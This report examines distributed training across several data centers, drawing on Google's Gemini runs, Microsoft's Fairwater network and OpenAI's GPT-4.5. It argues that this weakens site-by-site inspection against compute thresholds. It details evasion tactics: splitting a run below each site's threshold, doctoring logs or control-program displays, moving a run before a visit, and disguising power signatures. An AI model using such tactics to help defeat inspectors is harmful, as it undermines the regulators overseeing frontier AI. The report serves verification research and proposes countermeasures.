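# Training AI models across several data centers and the limits of inspecting one site

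## What an inspector looks for, and how one training run can occupy several sites

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips working together. For most of the field's history, those chips were in one data center or a few. Some companies now train a single model across several data centers at once, and others are building the networks to do it, mainly to get enough electricity. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts each to spare. Together they could power a ten-gigawatt training run, which hardly any single location could do. This matters for policy because several proposals for limiting the most capable AI depend on outsiders visiting data centers and working out what the machines there are doing.

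Such proposals usually state the limit as an amount of computation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a chip performs). The total above which a rule applies is its compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute thresholds are the usual way to identify frontier runs, which are training runs large enough to produce a model at or near the highest level of capability.

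### Presence and absence

Suppose a developer promises to stop its frontier training runs, and a regulator or a rival government wants to check this by visiting the developer's data centers. How much inspectors can determine from a visit depends on the claim they are testing.

Inspecting one site can be enough to prove the presence claim, that a frontier run is under way. If inspectors find a hundred thousand chips at work on one model, with records that put the run over the threshold, they don't need to look anywhere else. The absence claim, that the developer has no frontier run under way anywhere, covers the data centers the developer owns, the capacity it rents from cloud companies, a partner's machines in another country, and any capacity it has hidden. Clearing nine sites out of ten leaves this claim unproved, because the run may be at the tenth site or spread across all ten, with too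 little at any one of them to look like a frontier run.

Researchers on verification make much the same distinction under other names. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking what a developer declares from checking that it has left nothing out. They divide the second task into accounting for all use of known data centers and making sure that nobody has hidden data centers or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". Proposals for monitoring a single cluster tend to leave the search for hidden chips to others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to show that a cluster did no undeclared work, but puts undeclared chips elsewhere outside its scope. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025),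 on secure hardware that keeps verifiable records of what chips do, notes that complete records from one data center support a claim about what did not happen there, but no claim about unmonitored data centers.

### A training step, and how to split it

A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next from the text so far. The largest models have trillions. Training adjusts the parameters in steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the words that actually follow. In the backward pass, they work back through the model's layers to compute the gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how much a small change in that parameter would raise or lower the error. In the update, a program called the optimizer moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers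 the error. The next step then begins with a new batch. Answering users, called inference, requires only the forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that the backward pass and the update happen only in training.

No single chip could hold a large model in memory or process the training text in reasonable time, so developers divide the work. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each group computes its own gradient, the groups average their gradients, and all of them make the same update. If twenty machines each average a twentieth of the batch and then average their results, they get the same gradient as one machine processing the whole batch, apart from rounding. A model trained across several buildings therefore ends up essentially the same as one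 trained in a single building. Model parallelism instead divides a single copy of the model among chips. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within a layer, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips.

Distance slows model parallelism far more than data parallelism. Epoch AI puts the signal delay over 4,800 kilometers of fiber at 24 milliseconds. If each layer of a 100-layer model is split between two sites that far apart, and the sites trade results once per layer in each forward and backward pass, the delay adds almost five seconds to every step, before counting the time to send any data. With data parallelism, copies of the model only average their gradients, so the delay occurs about once per step. Developers therefore have good reason to keep model parallelism inside a site and use data parallelism between distant sites. Nvidia has tried this with a 340-billion-parameter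 model on two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

In synchronous training, every copy of the model exchanges updates with the others at every step and waits for them all, so the run goes only as fast as its slowest chip. Developers can reduce the waiting only so far by lengthening each step, because a longer step means a larger batch, and text added beyond the critical batch size teaches the model little. For a hypothetical run on 2,000 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read), Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens. The run would then need about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

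### The size of a run and the traffic it needs

The compute of a run follows from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip for AI, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format, and the technical page *LLM training* assumes 40 percent utilization. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A site with 5,000 would need about 19 months, and an inspector might reasonably approve it. Twenty such sites training one model together would need about 29 days, plus whatever time they lose to communication.

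How much they must communicate follows from the size of the model. The average traffic in each direction between two copies is roughly:

traffic = bytes per parameter × number of parameters ÷ step time ÷ steps between exchanges

For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, the gradient comes to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If each training step lasts 10 seconds, sending the gradient at every step takes 1.6 terabits per second each way. That is far more than an office connection can carry but modest for long-distance fiber. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, has a capacity of 200 terabits per second. If the copies of the model instead train alone for 100 steps and then exchange their accumulated changes, the average falls to 16 gigabits per second, compared with the 10 gigabits per second that Epoch AI uses as its figure for an enterprise internet connection. Google's DiLoCo methods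 are the best-known family of these low-communication training methods.

The formula gives an average data rate, but a synchronous run needs links with much more capacity than that, or the chips sit idle while the gradients travel. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical run with 72 trillion parameters and steps of about five seconds, which would average about 230 terabits per second at 2 bytes per parameter. The design calls for 6,000 terabits per second between neighboring sites so that each exchange fits into a quarter of a second. An inspector who finds a link far larger than the site's users could need therefore has reason to ask what it is for. A low-capacity link is weaker evidence that the site is not part of a larger run, because the developer may be exchanging data less often.

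### What a visit can show

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could check at a data center: chip identifiers against a declared inventory, total computing power against an agreed limit, chip activity logs, records of training runs, and signs of tampering. It also considers permanent on-site inspectors and short-notice visits like those the chemical weapons treaty allows. These checks differ a good deal in what they can prove.

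An inspector can use a chip count to calculate the most computing a site could have done, by setting utilization to 100 percent in the compute formula and assuming the chip's fastest number format. If a year of computing at that rate stays under the threshold, the site did not host a frontier run by itself that year, though it may have hosted a twentieth of one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on the count with "compute accounting", in which the operator documents what its chips did until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The accounts have to cover every site at once because small remainders add up. If 5 percent of chip-hours are unexplained at each of twenty equal sites, the total equals the full capacity of one site.

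Cabling shows which chips can exchange data, how fast, and how much data can leave the building. Traffic shows how much of that capacity the operator uses. Encryption hides whether the data are gradients or backups, so an inspector watching a line learns mostly the volume and timing of the traffic, unless a network tap records it for comparison with declared work. Even so, cables and traffic are among the few things in the building that can point to a second site.

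Power has had the most new research. The obvious method, converting a site's energy use into a number of operations, is weak. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models power draw as energy per operation times operations per second, plus overhead such as cooling. The operator controls the energy per operation, which varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the voltage, while an outside meter measures only the total. A cheater can therefore run the declared work with less energy per operation and use the energy saved for hidden work. In the worst case on Nvidia A100 chips, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.) That is an upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the expected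 energy hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 only under the most restrictive extra conditions, such as re-running the declared work at an observed operating point.

The rhythm of a site's power draw is more informative than the total. In synchronous training, the chips compute together at high power and then exchange gradients at lower power, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this cycle as it drifts. On simulated data, with a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it, and the strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. The detector still caught 87 percent of such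 runs within a day. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. These results favor the verifier, but a major limitation is that they come from a model of a data center, not a real one. The detector also responds to any load with a similar cycle, including some kinds of inference.

A sensor on the chip's own power supply picks up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models absent from the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar raised an alarm. It caught all 188 episodes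 of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. However, an operator who runs some training while the verifier is recording the permitted work can cause the detector to miss training later, and the fault won't show up as false alarms on declared work.

If a forbidden synchronous training run were split across twenty sites, even a perfect power sensor at one site would register much the same rhythm in the power draw as it would for a small permitted run. A verifier with meters at all twenty sites could in principle compare the timing to look for a shared run, since the copies in a synchronous run take their training steps together.

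Logs can identify the training run directly by recording the model, the number of steps and perhaps the other sites involved. But the operator keeps the logs and could doctor them, which Wasil and colleagues list as an evasion technique. To check the logs, Scher and Thiergart propose re-running a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. A successful re-run confirms the sampled entry but can't show whether other entries are missing.

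Staff may know about buildings that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues rate interviews and whistleblower programs as useful for every part of verification, including hidden sites, and as fairly simple to set up. How well these methods work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. Spreading a run across many sites may involve more people who could talk, which would be one of the few ways it helps the inspector.

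### The assumption of one large cluster

Site-by-site verification means inspecting facilities one at a time and judging each by what is there. Using it to show that no frontier training run is under way assumes that such a run needs one large cluster, too big to hide. If that is true, inspectors only have to find the few clusters of that size and clear each one.

Much of the early thinking about inspection relied on the target being large, as a 2024 survey by Wasil and colleagues shows. They sort ten methods by how much cooperation each needs from the suspected country. Satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and developers need the country's consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting need agreements on the design of the chips themselves. Infrared images reveal a data center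 by its waste heat, and customs data reveal a surge in chip imports, and both work best when the target is large. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations, and that the methods needing no access are limited when a developer distributes its computing over several smaller sites.

Compute governance still assumes that large training runs are physically detectable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, argues that compute is detectable because large-scale development needs substantial hardware, often in large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the physical detectability of frontier runs "the foundational premise of compute governance" and warns that this detectability could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

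Scher and Thiergart call 100,000 H100s in one place "a large and likely detectable quantity". If the same chips were divided among twenty data centers, each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. By their count, the world already had about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts. They think a government determined to cheat would accept a 30 percent higher cost to keep a run secret. They base this judgment on what they describe as a cursory reading of the research on distributed training, so the 30 percent figure is only illustrative.

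Their argument about incentives does not depend on the exact figure. Without a ban, companies mostly prefer big campuses because they are simpler to run, and Epoch AI expects companies to build up single sites before they spread a run across several. A ban changes that preference. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report states that monitoring large data centers gives would-be cheaters a reason to distribute their runs over small ones. Google's Gemini runs had already shown, before the 2024 survey appeared, that a frontier run can extend beyond a single cluster.

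## Google's Gemini runs

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the models it launched in December 2023, on chips in several data centers at once. The company disclosed this and has since disclosed much the same about Gemini 2.5. These runs are useful to people designing inspections because they show how a commercial developer splits a frontier run for ordinary business reasons, but Google has withheld most of the numbers an inspector would want.

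### Superpods in several data centers

Google trains Gemini on TPUs (tensor processing units), AI chips of its own design. It groups them into superpods, or simply pods, whose chips share a dedicated fast network. A superpod of the fourth-generation chip, TPU v4, has 4,096 chips in 64 cubes of 64. Optical switches connect the cubes, using tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another. *Gemini* (Google's Gemini Team, 2023) reports that the switches can reconnect the cubes in a new arrangement in around ten seconds. An inspector can therefore learn from the cables which cubes could work together, but needs the switch settings to know which ones do, and those settings may have been different an hour before the visit.

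Google trained Gemini Ultra on several superpods, using model parallelism within each superpod and data parallelism across them. Training was synchronous, and the superpods exchanged gradients over Google's own network, within and between data centers. The software scheduled these exchanges in advance to overlap with computation, and step times hardly varied.

Google's largest training job spent 97 percent of its elapsed time on useful new steps, up from 85 percent under Google's earlier approach. The gain came from faster recovery after hardware failures, so the figure doesn't measure how much the distance between buildings slowed training.

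The technical report's phrase "multiple datacenters" could mean neighboring buildings on one campus, which an inspector would visit as a single site. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was more specific the week after the launch, telling the trade publication Data Center Dynamics (DCD) that "it was trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He added that Google does not disclose how many. Kurian said Google split the run for resilience, in case one location had power trouble, and to get the space and electricity for a larger cluster. Neither reason involves concealment, so an inspector can't treat a split run as a sign of cheating.

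Google has not said which sites it used, but *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, described the likely locations. According to the analysis, Google's software could divide a synchronous run among superpods on a campus and among campuses in a region. The analysis identified two main regions, one in Ohio and one on the border of Iowa and Nebraska. The second had three sites about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away, in Lincoln. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel 50 miles through fiber, a delay that hardly matters for an exchange that happens once per training step.

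### From Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 4

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes a larger version of the same design. Google again used synchronous data parallelism, this time across multiple superpods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in multiple data centers. Gemini 2.5 was the first model family Google trained on the TPU v5p, so Gemini 1.5 was trained on an older chip.

The main advances in training software since Gemini 1.5 were in handling failures, which interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. When a slice (a block of chips within a superpod) failed, the system continued training with the remaining slices. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. The run then continued at about 97 percent of its normal speed until the failed slice recovered. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4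 percent of the time computing.

Google's description of Gemini 2.5's training doesn't specify whether the data centers were on different campuses. That seems likely, given how the company trained Ultra, but no statement like Kurian's confirms it. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four Google engineers, still uses Gemini 2.5 as its example of training in several data centers, but doesn't give the number of sites either.

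Google disclosed less about Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the hardware as TPUs and the software as JAX and Pathways, Google's systems for programming and coordinating them. It does not give the chip generation, the number of chips or the sites.

Google had described machines suited to much larger runs by the time Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its next frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, 2026. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, explained how Google operates superpods of Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. Each superpod has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes, and Google can join cubes from several superpods over its data center network for the largest jobs. Google uses the reliability methods described in the paper to build its own most advanced models. These sources are evidence of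 what Google can do, but they don't show where it trained Gemini 4.

### The numbers Google keeps back

Even for Ultra and Gemini 2.5, Google has not published the number of sites or superpods, or how it divided the chips among sites. It has published much more detail about small models. According to *Gemma* (2024), a report on a family of open models, Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 16 pods of 256 chips each (4,096 in all) and the 2-billion-parameter version on two such pods.

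Outside estimates for Ultra range from 12 to 19 superpods, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. They rest largely on press and analyst reports about how many TPUs Google owned, and Google did not necessarily use all of them for this run. Outside estimates of the total compute are highly uncertain, ranging from about 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, but the whole range is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

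### What one superpod would reveal

With the right sensors or software access, inspectors at one of Ultra's sites during the run could have established that the machines were training a large model. Each superpod held at least one full copy of the model, so the forward pass, the backward pass and the update all happened there.

Google published the layout it used to train its small Gemma models. Each pod training the 7-billion-parameter model held 16 copies of it, and the run used 16 pods, or 256 copies. An inspector with full access to the chips in one pod would have counted 16 copies and could not have worked out the size of the run from that. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, raises a more basic difficulty: a regulator that finds one part of a distributed run may be unable to prove that it belongs to anything larger.

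Measuring the traffic would help less than one might expect. In a ring all-reduce, a standard way to average gradients, the participants pass pieces of the gradient around a circle. Each of *N* participants sends

data sent per step = 2 × (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* × size of the gradient

Each participant sends 1.83 times the size of the gradient if there are 12 participants, and 1.89 times if there are 19. An inspector would have to measure the traffic, and know the gradient's size, to within about 3 percent to tell the low estimate for Ultra from the high one.

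Google's debugging methods suggest a better test. The Gemini Team described the infrastructure behind Ultra as fully deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the software used this property to find faulty chips by immediately repeating any step with suspicious results and comparing the two attempts. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware faults.

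Inspectors could borrow the idea to check an operator's claim that a superpod is training a model by itself. They could record the model's state before a step, the batch of data and the state afterward, then repeat the step on trusted chips of the same type. If the superpod had averaged its gradient with those of eleven others, the repeated step would produce different parameters, which would be good evidence that something had come in from outside. The mismatch would not directly show how many other copies there were, because the superpod receives only a single average. The inspectors would also have to read the model's state directly from the chips, since an operator could supply files from a different, smaller run.

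### A hypothetical split over six sites

The compute formula shows how modest each site's share could be. A TPU v4 chip peaks at 275 trillion operations per second. One superpod at 50 percent utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, therefore yields

4,096 × 275 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If a developer put two such superpods at each of six sites, each site would do about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, while the six together would do about 5.8 × 10²⁵, nearly six times the threshold. This split is hypothetical. The total of 12 superpods is the low estimate for Ultra, and Google has never disclosed how it distributed them. The EU rule counts all the training that goes into a model, so the split would not exempt the developer. But an inspector who compared each site's own total with the threshold would clear all six.

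Each site is only slightly below the threshold and, at the same pace, would cross 10²⁵ FLOP on its own after 103 days. An inspector who only counted chips and assumed full utilization would calculate 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP per site and would have to ask for operating records before clearing it. A developer could avoid that request by using twelve sites with one superpod each, because a single TPU v4 superpod running at peak speed for 100 days stays below the threshold.

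Newer chips change the picture. The table applies the same assumptions to the chip speeds and superpod sizes that Jouppi and colleagues give.

| Chip | Chips per superpod | Peak speed per chip, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | FLOP per superpod in 100 days at 50% utilization | Days for one superpod to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 275 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 206 |
| TPU v5p | 8,960 | 459 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 56 |
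| Ironwood | 9,216 | 2,307 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 11 |

Inspectors who found a whole Ironwood superpod training one model would need only 11 days of records to show that the run had passed the EU threshold, so they could prove the presence claim at that site alone. The same superpod would take about 109 days to reach the threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

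However, a developer can split a superpod between jobs. Vasudev and Pichika calculate that an Ironwood superpod will have at least 130 of its 144 cubes fully working for 95 percent of a month. They suggest using those for the main training run and the remaining capacity for experiments, inference and testing. The other 14 cubes hold 896 chips. If all of them were working, they could do 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 50 percent utilization, almost as much as two TPU v4 superpods. With current hardware, a site's share of the six-site run could fit in what looks like spare capacity, next to a legitimate job using about nine times as many chips.

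### The program that controls the run

Google coordinates Gemini training centrally, so one might object that a run's software would reveal the run at the first site inspectors entered. For both Ultra and Gemini 2.5, a single Python program directed the entire run, and for Gemini 2.5 the Gemini Team described it as having "a global view of the system state". It could gather measurements from the machines, find slow ones and trace faulty calculations to particular chips.

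Anyone able to read that program's state and configuration would probably learn how many superpods the run used, where they were and how many steps it had completed. The total compute would follow from a standard approximation that Rahman also uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

(For models like Gemini 2.5, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the relevant count is the number used per token.) If inspectors had this access and could trust what they saw, one site could show the full extent of a run spread over six.

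Inspectors would first have to find the machine that runs the control program. Google hasn't disclosed where it is, and such a program doesn't need to be near any of the chips it directs. Inspectors at another site might find only machines that carry out instructions and record their own part of the work. They would then need administrator access to a computer in another building, perhaps in another country. They would also need permission to read the code and configuration files, and engineers willing to explain them.

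Developers would resist this because the control program contains many of their methods for keeping large runs going through failures. Patel and colleagues observed that AI labs had effectively stopped publishing these methods because they considered them so valuable. Scher and Thiergart favor limits on the data that groups of chips can exchange, partly because inspectors could enforce them without seeing any code.

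Trusting the display is even harder, because an operator could show inspectors an edited copy of the program in which the run has two superpods instead of twelve. Inspectors could check that every chip in the room appears in the program's records and that the step counts match, but these checks would miss the other ten superpods because they would be somewhere else. To detect the deception, inspectors would need evidence from outside the log, such as unexplained traffic or a step that gives a different result when repeated.

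Google uses one program to direct everything because this simplifies its engineers' work. A developer planning to cheat could instead give each site its own control program and have the sites exchange only updates to the model, which would be easier with the low-communication methods that Google has developed since. Inspectors with full access to one site should still find an address to which it sends updates. That address could lead them to a second site or only to a relay.

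Google built its training software to continue after hardware failures. An operator with notice of a visit could also use similar software to withdraw a site's chips from the run, give them innocent work for a day and bring them back afterward. Inspectors might find little on disk. When training Ultra, Google recovered from failures using copies of the model in the memory of other chips instead of regularly saving the model to storage, so a returning superpod could get the current model from one that had kept running.

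This favors surprise visits, which would also allow one more test. Inspectors could order a pause at one site and watch the power meters at every other site they know of. In a synchronous run, the other copies would have to stop until the software reorganized the work without the missing chips. If Google's figure of tens of seconds for a failed slice also held for a whole site, the interruption would last long enough for an ordinary power meter to register. The test requires meters already in place at the other sites, so it can only connect sites that inspectors already know about.

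Job logs are similarly limited as evidence that no frontier run is under way. The control program for one run need not list the developer's other runs. The developer's scheduling system, which assigns jobs to machines, would list many more, but only those on machines it manages. Both could omit chips that the developer rents from another company or has never declared.

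## Microsoft's Fairwater network and the models trained on it

Google has confirmed that it trained frontier models in several data centers but has published little about the links between them. Microsoft, by contrast, has described the buildings, chips and fiber of its Fairwater network in some detail, and it advertises the network as a way to train one model at several sites. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, a major user of the network, appears to have named a model trained that way.

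### Two sites and the fiber between them

Fairwater is a family of data centers that Microsoft designed for training and running AI models. The first two are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia, roughly 700 miles apart, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Activates Fairwater AI Superfactory*.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (November 2025) describes the Fairwater design. Each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) and draws about 140 kilowatts. Very fast short links join the GPUs within a rack, and an Ethernet network connects the racks at 800 gigabits per second per GPU. The buildings have two stories to keep the cables short. Microsoft says this network can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs at one site. The estimate in Rojas's *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (2026) is consistent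 with that scale.

A separate optical network, the AI wide-area network (AI WAN), connects the sites to each other and to Microsoft's older AI supercomputers. Microsoft reports adding more than 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in a year. The industry usually counts every strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft does too, a single 700-mile cable with 144 strands accounts for about 100,000 of those miles. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, some of the network runs on repurposed cable that the company bought years ago.

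The technical notes *Multicluster training* quote Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, as giving the network's capacity as "up to 400 terabits" at a 2025 conference. He presumably meant terabits per second for the whole AI WAN, so the Wisconsin–Atlanta link may have less. Inside a site, 100,000 GPUs with 800 gigabits per second each have a total of 80,000 terabits per second, 200 times Guthrie's figure. Developers who want to use both sites for one run therefore have to choose carefully what they send between them.

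The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft finished starting up the equipment at the Wisconsin site in April 2026, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), and announced on June 23 that the first data center there was in full operation. A second is due to open in 2028, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026), and Mount Pleasant's village board has approved up to 15 (Lehr, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*, 2026). Microsoft was already describing the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites as directly connected in November 2025, five months before Wisconsin's equipment was fully running. It doesn't appear to have published anything since then on how much traffic the link carries.

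### What can cross 700 miles

Light travels through fiber at about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so the shortest possible delay over 700 miles (1,127 kilometers) is

1,127 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 5.6 milliseconds one way

A real cable bends around obstacles, so the signal takes longer. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 6.5 microseconds between machines in different parts of the network within a large cluster of the same generation of Nvidia chips. The trip from Atlanta to Wisconsin takes more than 800 times as long.

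Data parallelism easily tolerates this delay. To average their gradients, each site can send half of its gradient to the other, add the half it receives to its own matching half, and send back the sum. These two exchanges add about 11 milliseconds to a training step that may last several seconds.

The amount of data is a tighter limit than the delay. The 16-terabit gradient of a model with a trillion parameters would take 0.04 seconds to send at 400 terabits per second. But Microsoft says the network should support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At 200 trillion, the gradient would be 3,200 terabits and take 8 seconds to send, even using the whole AI WAN. Developers can keep chips from waiting for some of that time. NVIDIA describes sending the data in chunks while the chips keep computing, and keeping a complete set of the optimizer's working data at each site so that it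 doesn't have to be sent between sites. Developers can also exchange updates less often.

Some kinds of model parallelism would be far too slow over this distance. MAI-Base-1, a model that Microsoft trained in 2026, has 78 layers. Every second layer sends each token to 8 of 512 "experts", small subnetworks that may be on different chips, and then collects the results. If half the experts were in Georgia and half in Wisconsin, a forward and backward pass would need 156 crossings, one after another, taking at least 0.9 seconds in total, compared with about a thousandth of a second inside a cluster.

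Pipeline parallelism is more feasible. With the first 39 layers at one site and the rest at the other, the data for each portion of text crosses between the sites once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. A developer has little reason to split a model this way when either site can hold all of it, but if one did, inspectors at either site would find only half the model.

### A network without a named model

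Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described Fairwater in late 2025 as "a network of sites supporting that one job". In the same article, Mark Russinovich, Microsoft's chief technology officer for Azure, said that developers would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Together, these remarks suggest that Speirs was describing the network's intended use rather than a training run that had already happened.

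OpenAI trains frontier models at Fairwater. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers among OpenAI's largest training machines, along with a site in Abilene, Texas, that it uses with Oracle. It doesn't name the models trained there or mention a training run across sites. Araujo and colleagues, who include engineers from OpenAI and Microsoft, describe synchronous training jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs. Their network design can connect about 131,000 GPUs in one cluster, so neither job needed a second site. They briefly mention that the method can also send data between clusters, but report no training job that did so.

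Microsoft's best-documented in-house model was trained in one place. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) states that the company trained MAI-Base-1 on about 8,000 GPUs in "a single logical cluster at one site", and that it trained the finished model mainly in Phoenix, Arizona. The company used one cluster because it offered identical chips, racks known to be healthy, stable scheduling and predictable access to storage. These advantages would appeal to any developer whose run fits at one site.

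MAI-Base-1 did fit, because the run was fairly small. The model uses 34.7 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, so

6 × 34.7 × 10⁹ × 33.55 × 10¹² ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, not counting the reinforcement learning that followed. It is weak evidence of how Microsoft would train a model ten or a hundred times larger.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has cited Microsoft's spending as evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI worked out how to train across data centers some time ago. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes him as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. A company is unlikely to spend that much on a passing experiment, but the same fiber can carry backups, training data and answers to users, so the contracts don't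 prove that a multi-site training run took place.

### GPT-4.5 and its several clusters

OpenAI has said more about an earlier model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, before either Fairwater site opened. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model for chat so far. In OpenAI's video *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the necessary computing power "was not available as part of one cluster" and added, "We had to go to multicluster training". The technical notes *GPT-4.5* reproduce both remarks.

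Tootoonchian was talking about clusters, and two clusters can be on the same campus. SemiAnalysis describes a Microsoft complex in Arizona that grew one building at a time, with a new generation of chips in each phase, until it had about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings. Inspectors would visit a complex like that as one site, however many clusters it contained.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's training jobs span more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such runs, cites OpenAI as an example of a developer using many compute sites. A paper on power management, which *Multicluster training* attributes to OpenAI, states that a large job can fill most of a data center "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". A multi-site run is therefore plausible for GPT-4.5, but Tootoonchian's remarks establish only that the run used more than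 one cluster.

### Work that moves

Microsoft says the AI WAN allows "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads" among its sites. Besides the main training run, those workloads include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. The purpose is to keep expensive chips busy. Because a site may switch from answering users' questions to training a model within days, an inspector's finding about it holds only for the period the evidence covers.

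A developer could use the network to move a training run quickly. The full state of a run, meaning the parameters and the optimizer's working data, commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, or 128 terabits. A developer could copy this to another site in 32 seconds using 1 percent of the AI WAN's stated capacity. Restarting the job would take longer, but the developer could still move the run on the morning inspectors were due to arrive.

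A site this large could also complete a frontier run between two inspections. Suppose Atlanta has the estimated 304,279 chips and each is only as fast as an H100, though Fairwater's Blackwell chips are faster. At 40 percent utilization, they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten days. Inspectors who came once a month and looked only at what was running that day could miss the entire run. They would need records covering every day since their last visit, as in the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose.

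Those records would have to track each training job as well as each building. If a model trains for ten days in Georgia and ten in Wisconsin, each site's records may be accurate and still show only half the compute. A job identifier that stays the same when the work moves would solve this, as long as the operator can't rename the job at the second site. Inspectors could check for renaming by comparing the model's saved state at the end of one job with its state at the start of the next.

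### Microsoft's buildings, OpenAI's runs

SemiAnalysis describes Fairwater as Microsoft's next generation of clusters for OpenAI. If OpenAI promised a government that it would stop frontier training and welcome inspectors, the inspectors could enter Microsoft's buildings only if Microsoft also agreed or was legally required to let them in. Microsoft's own AI teams also use the network, so inspectors could find several developers' computing jobs in one building and would have to establish whose they were.

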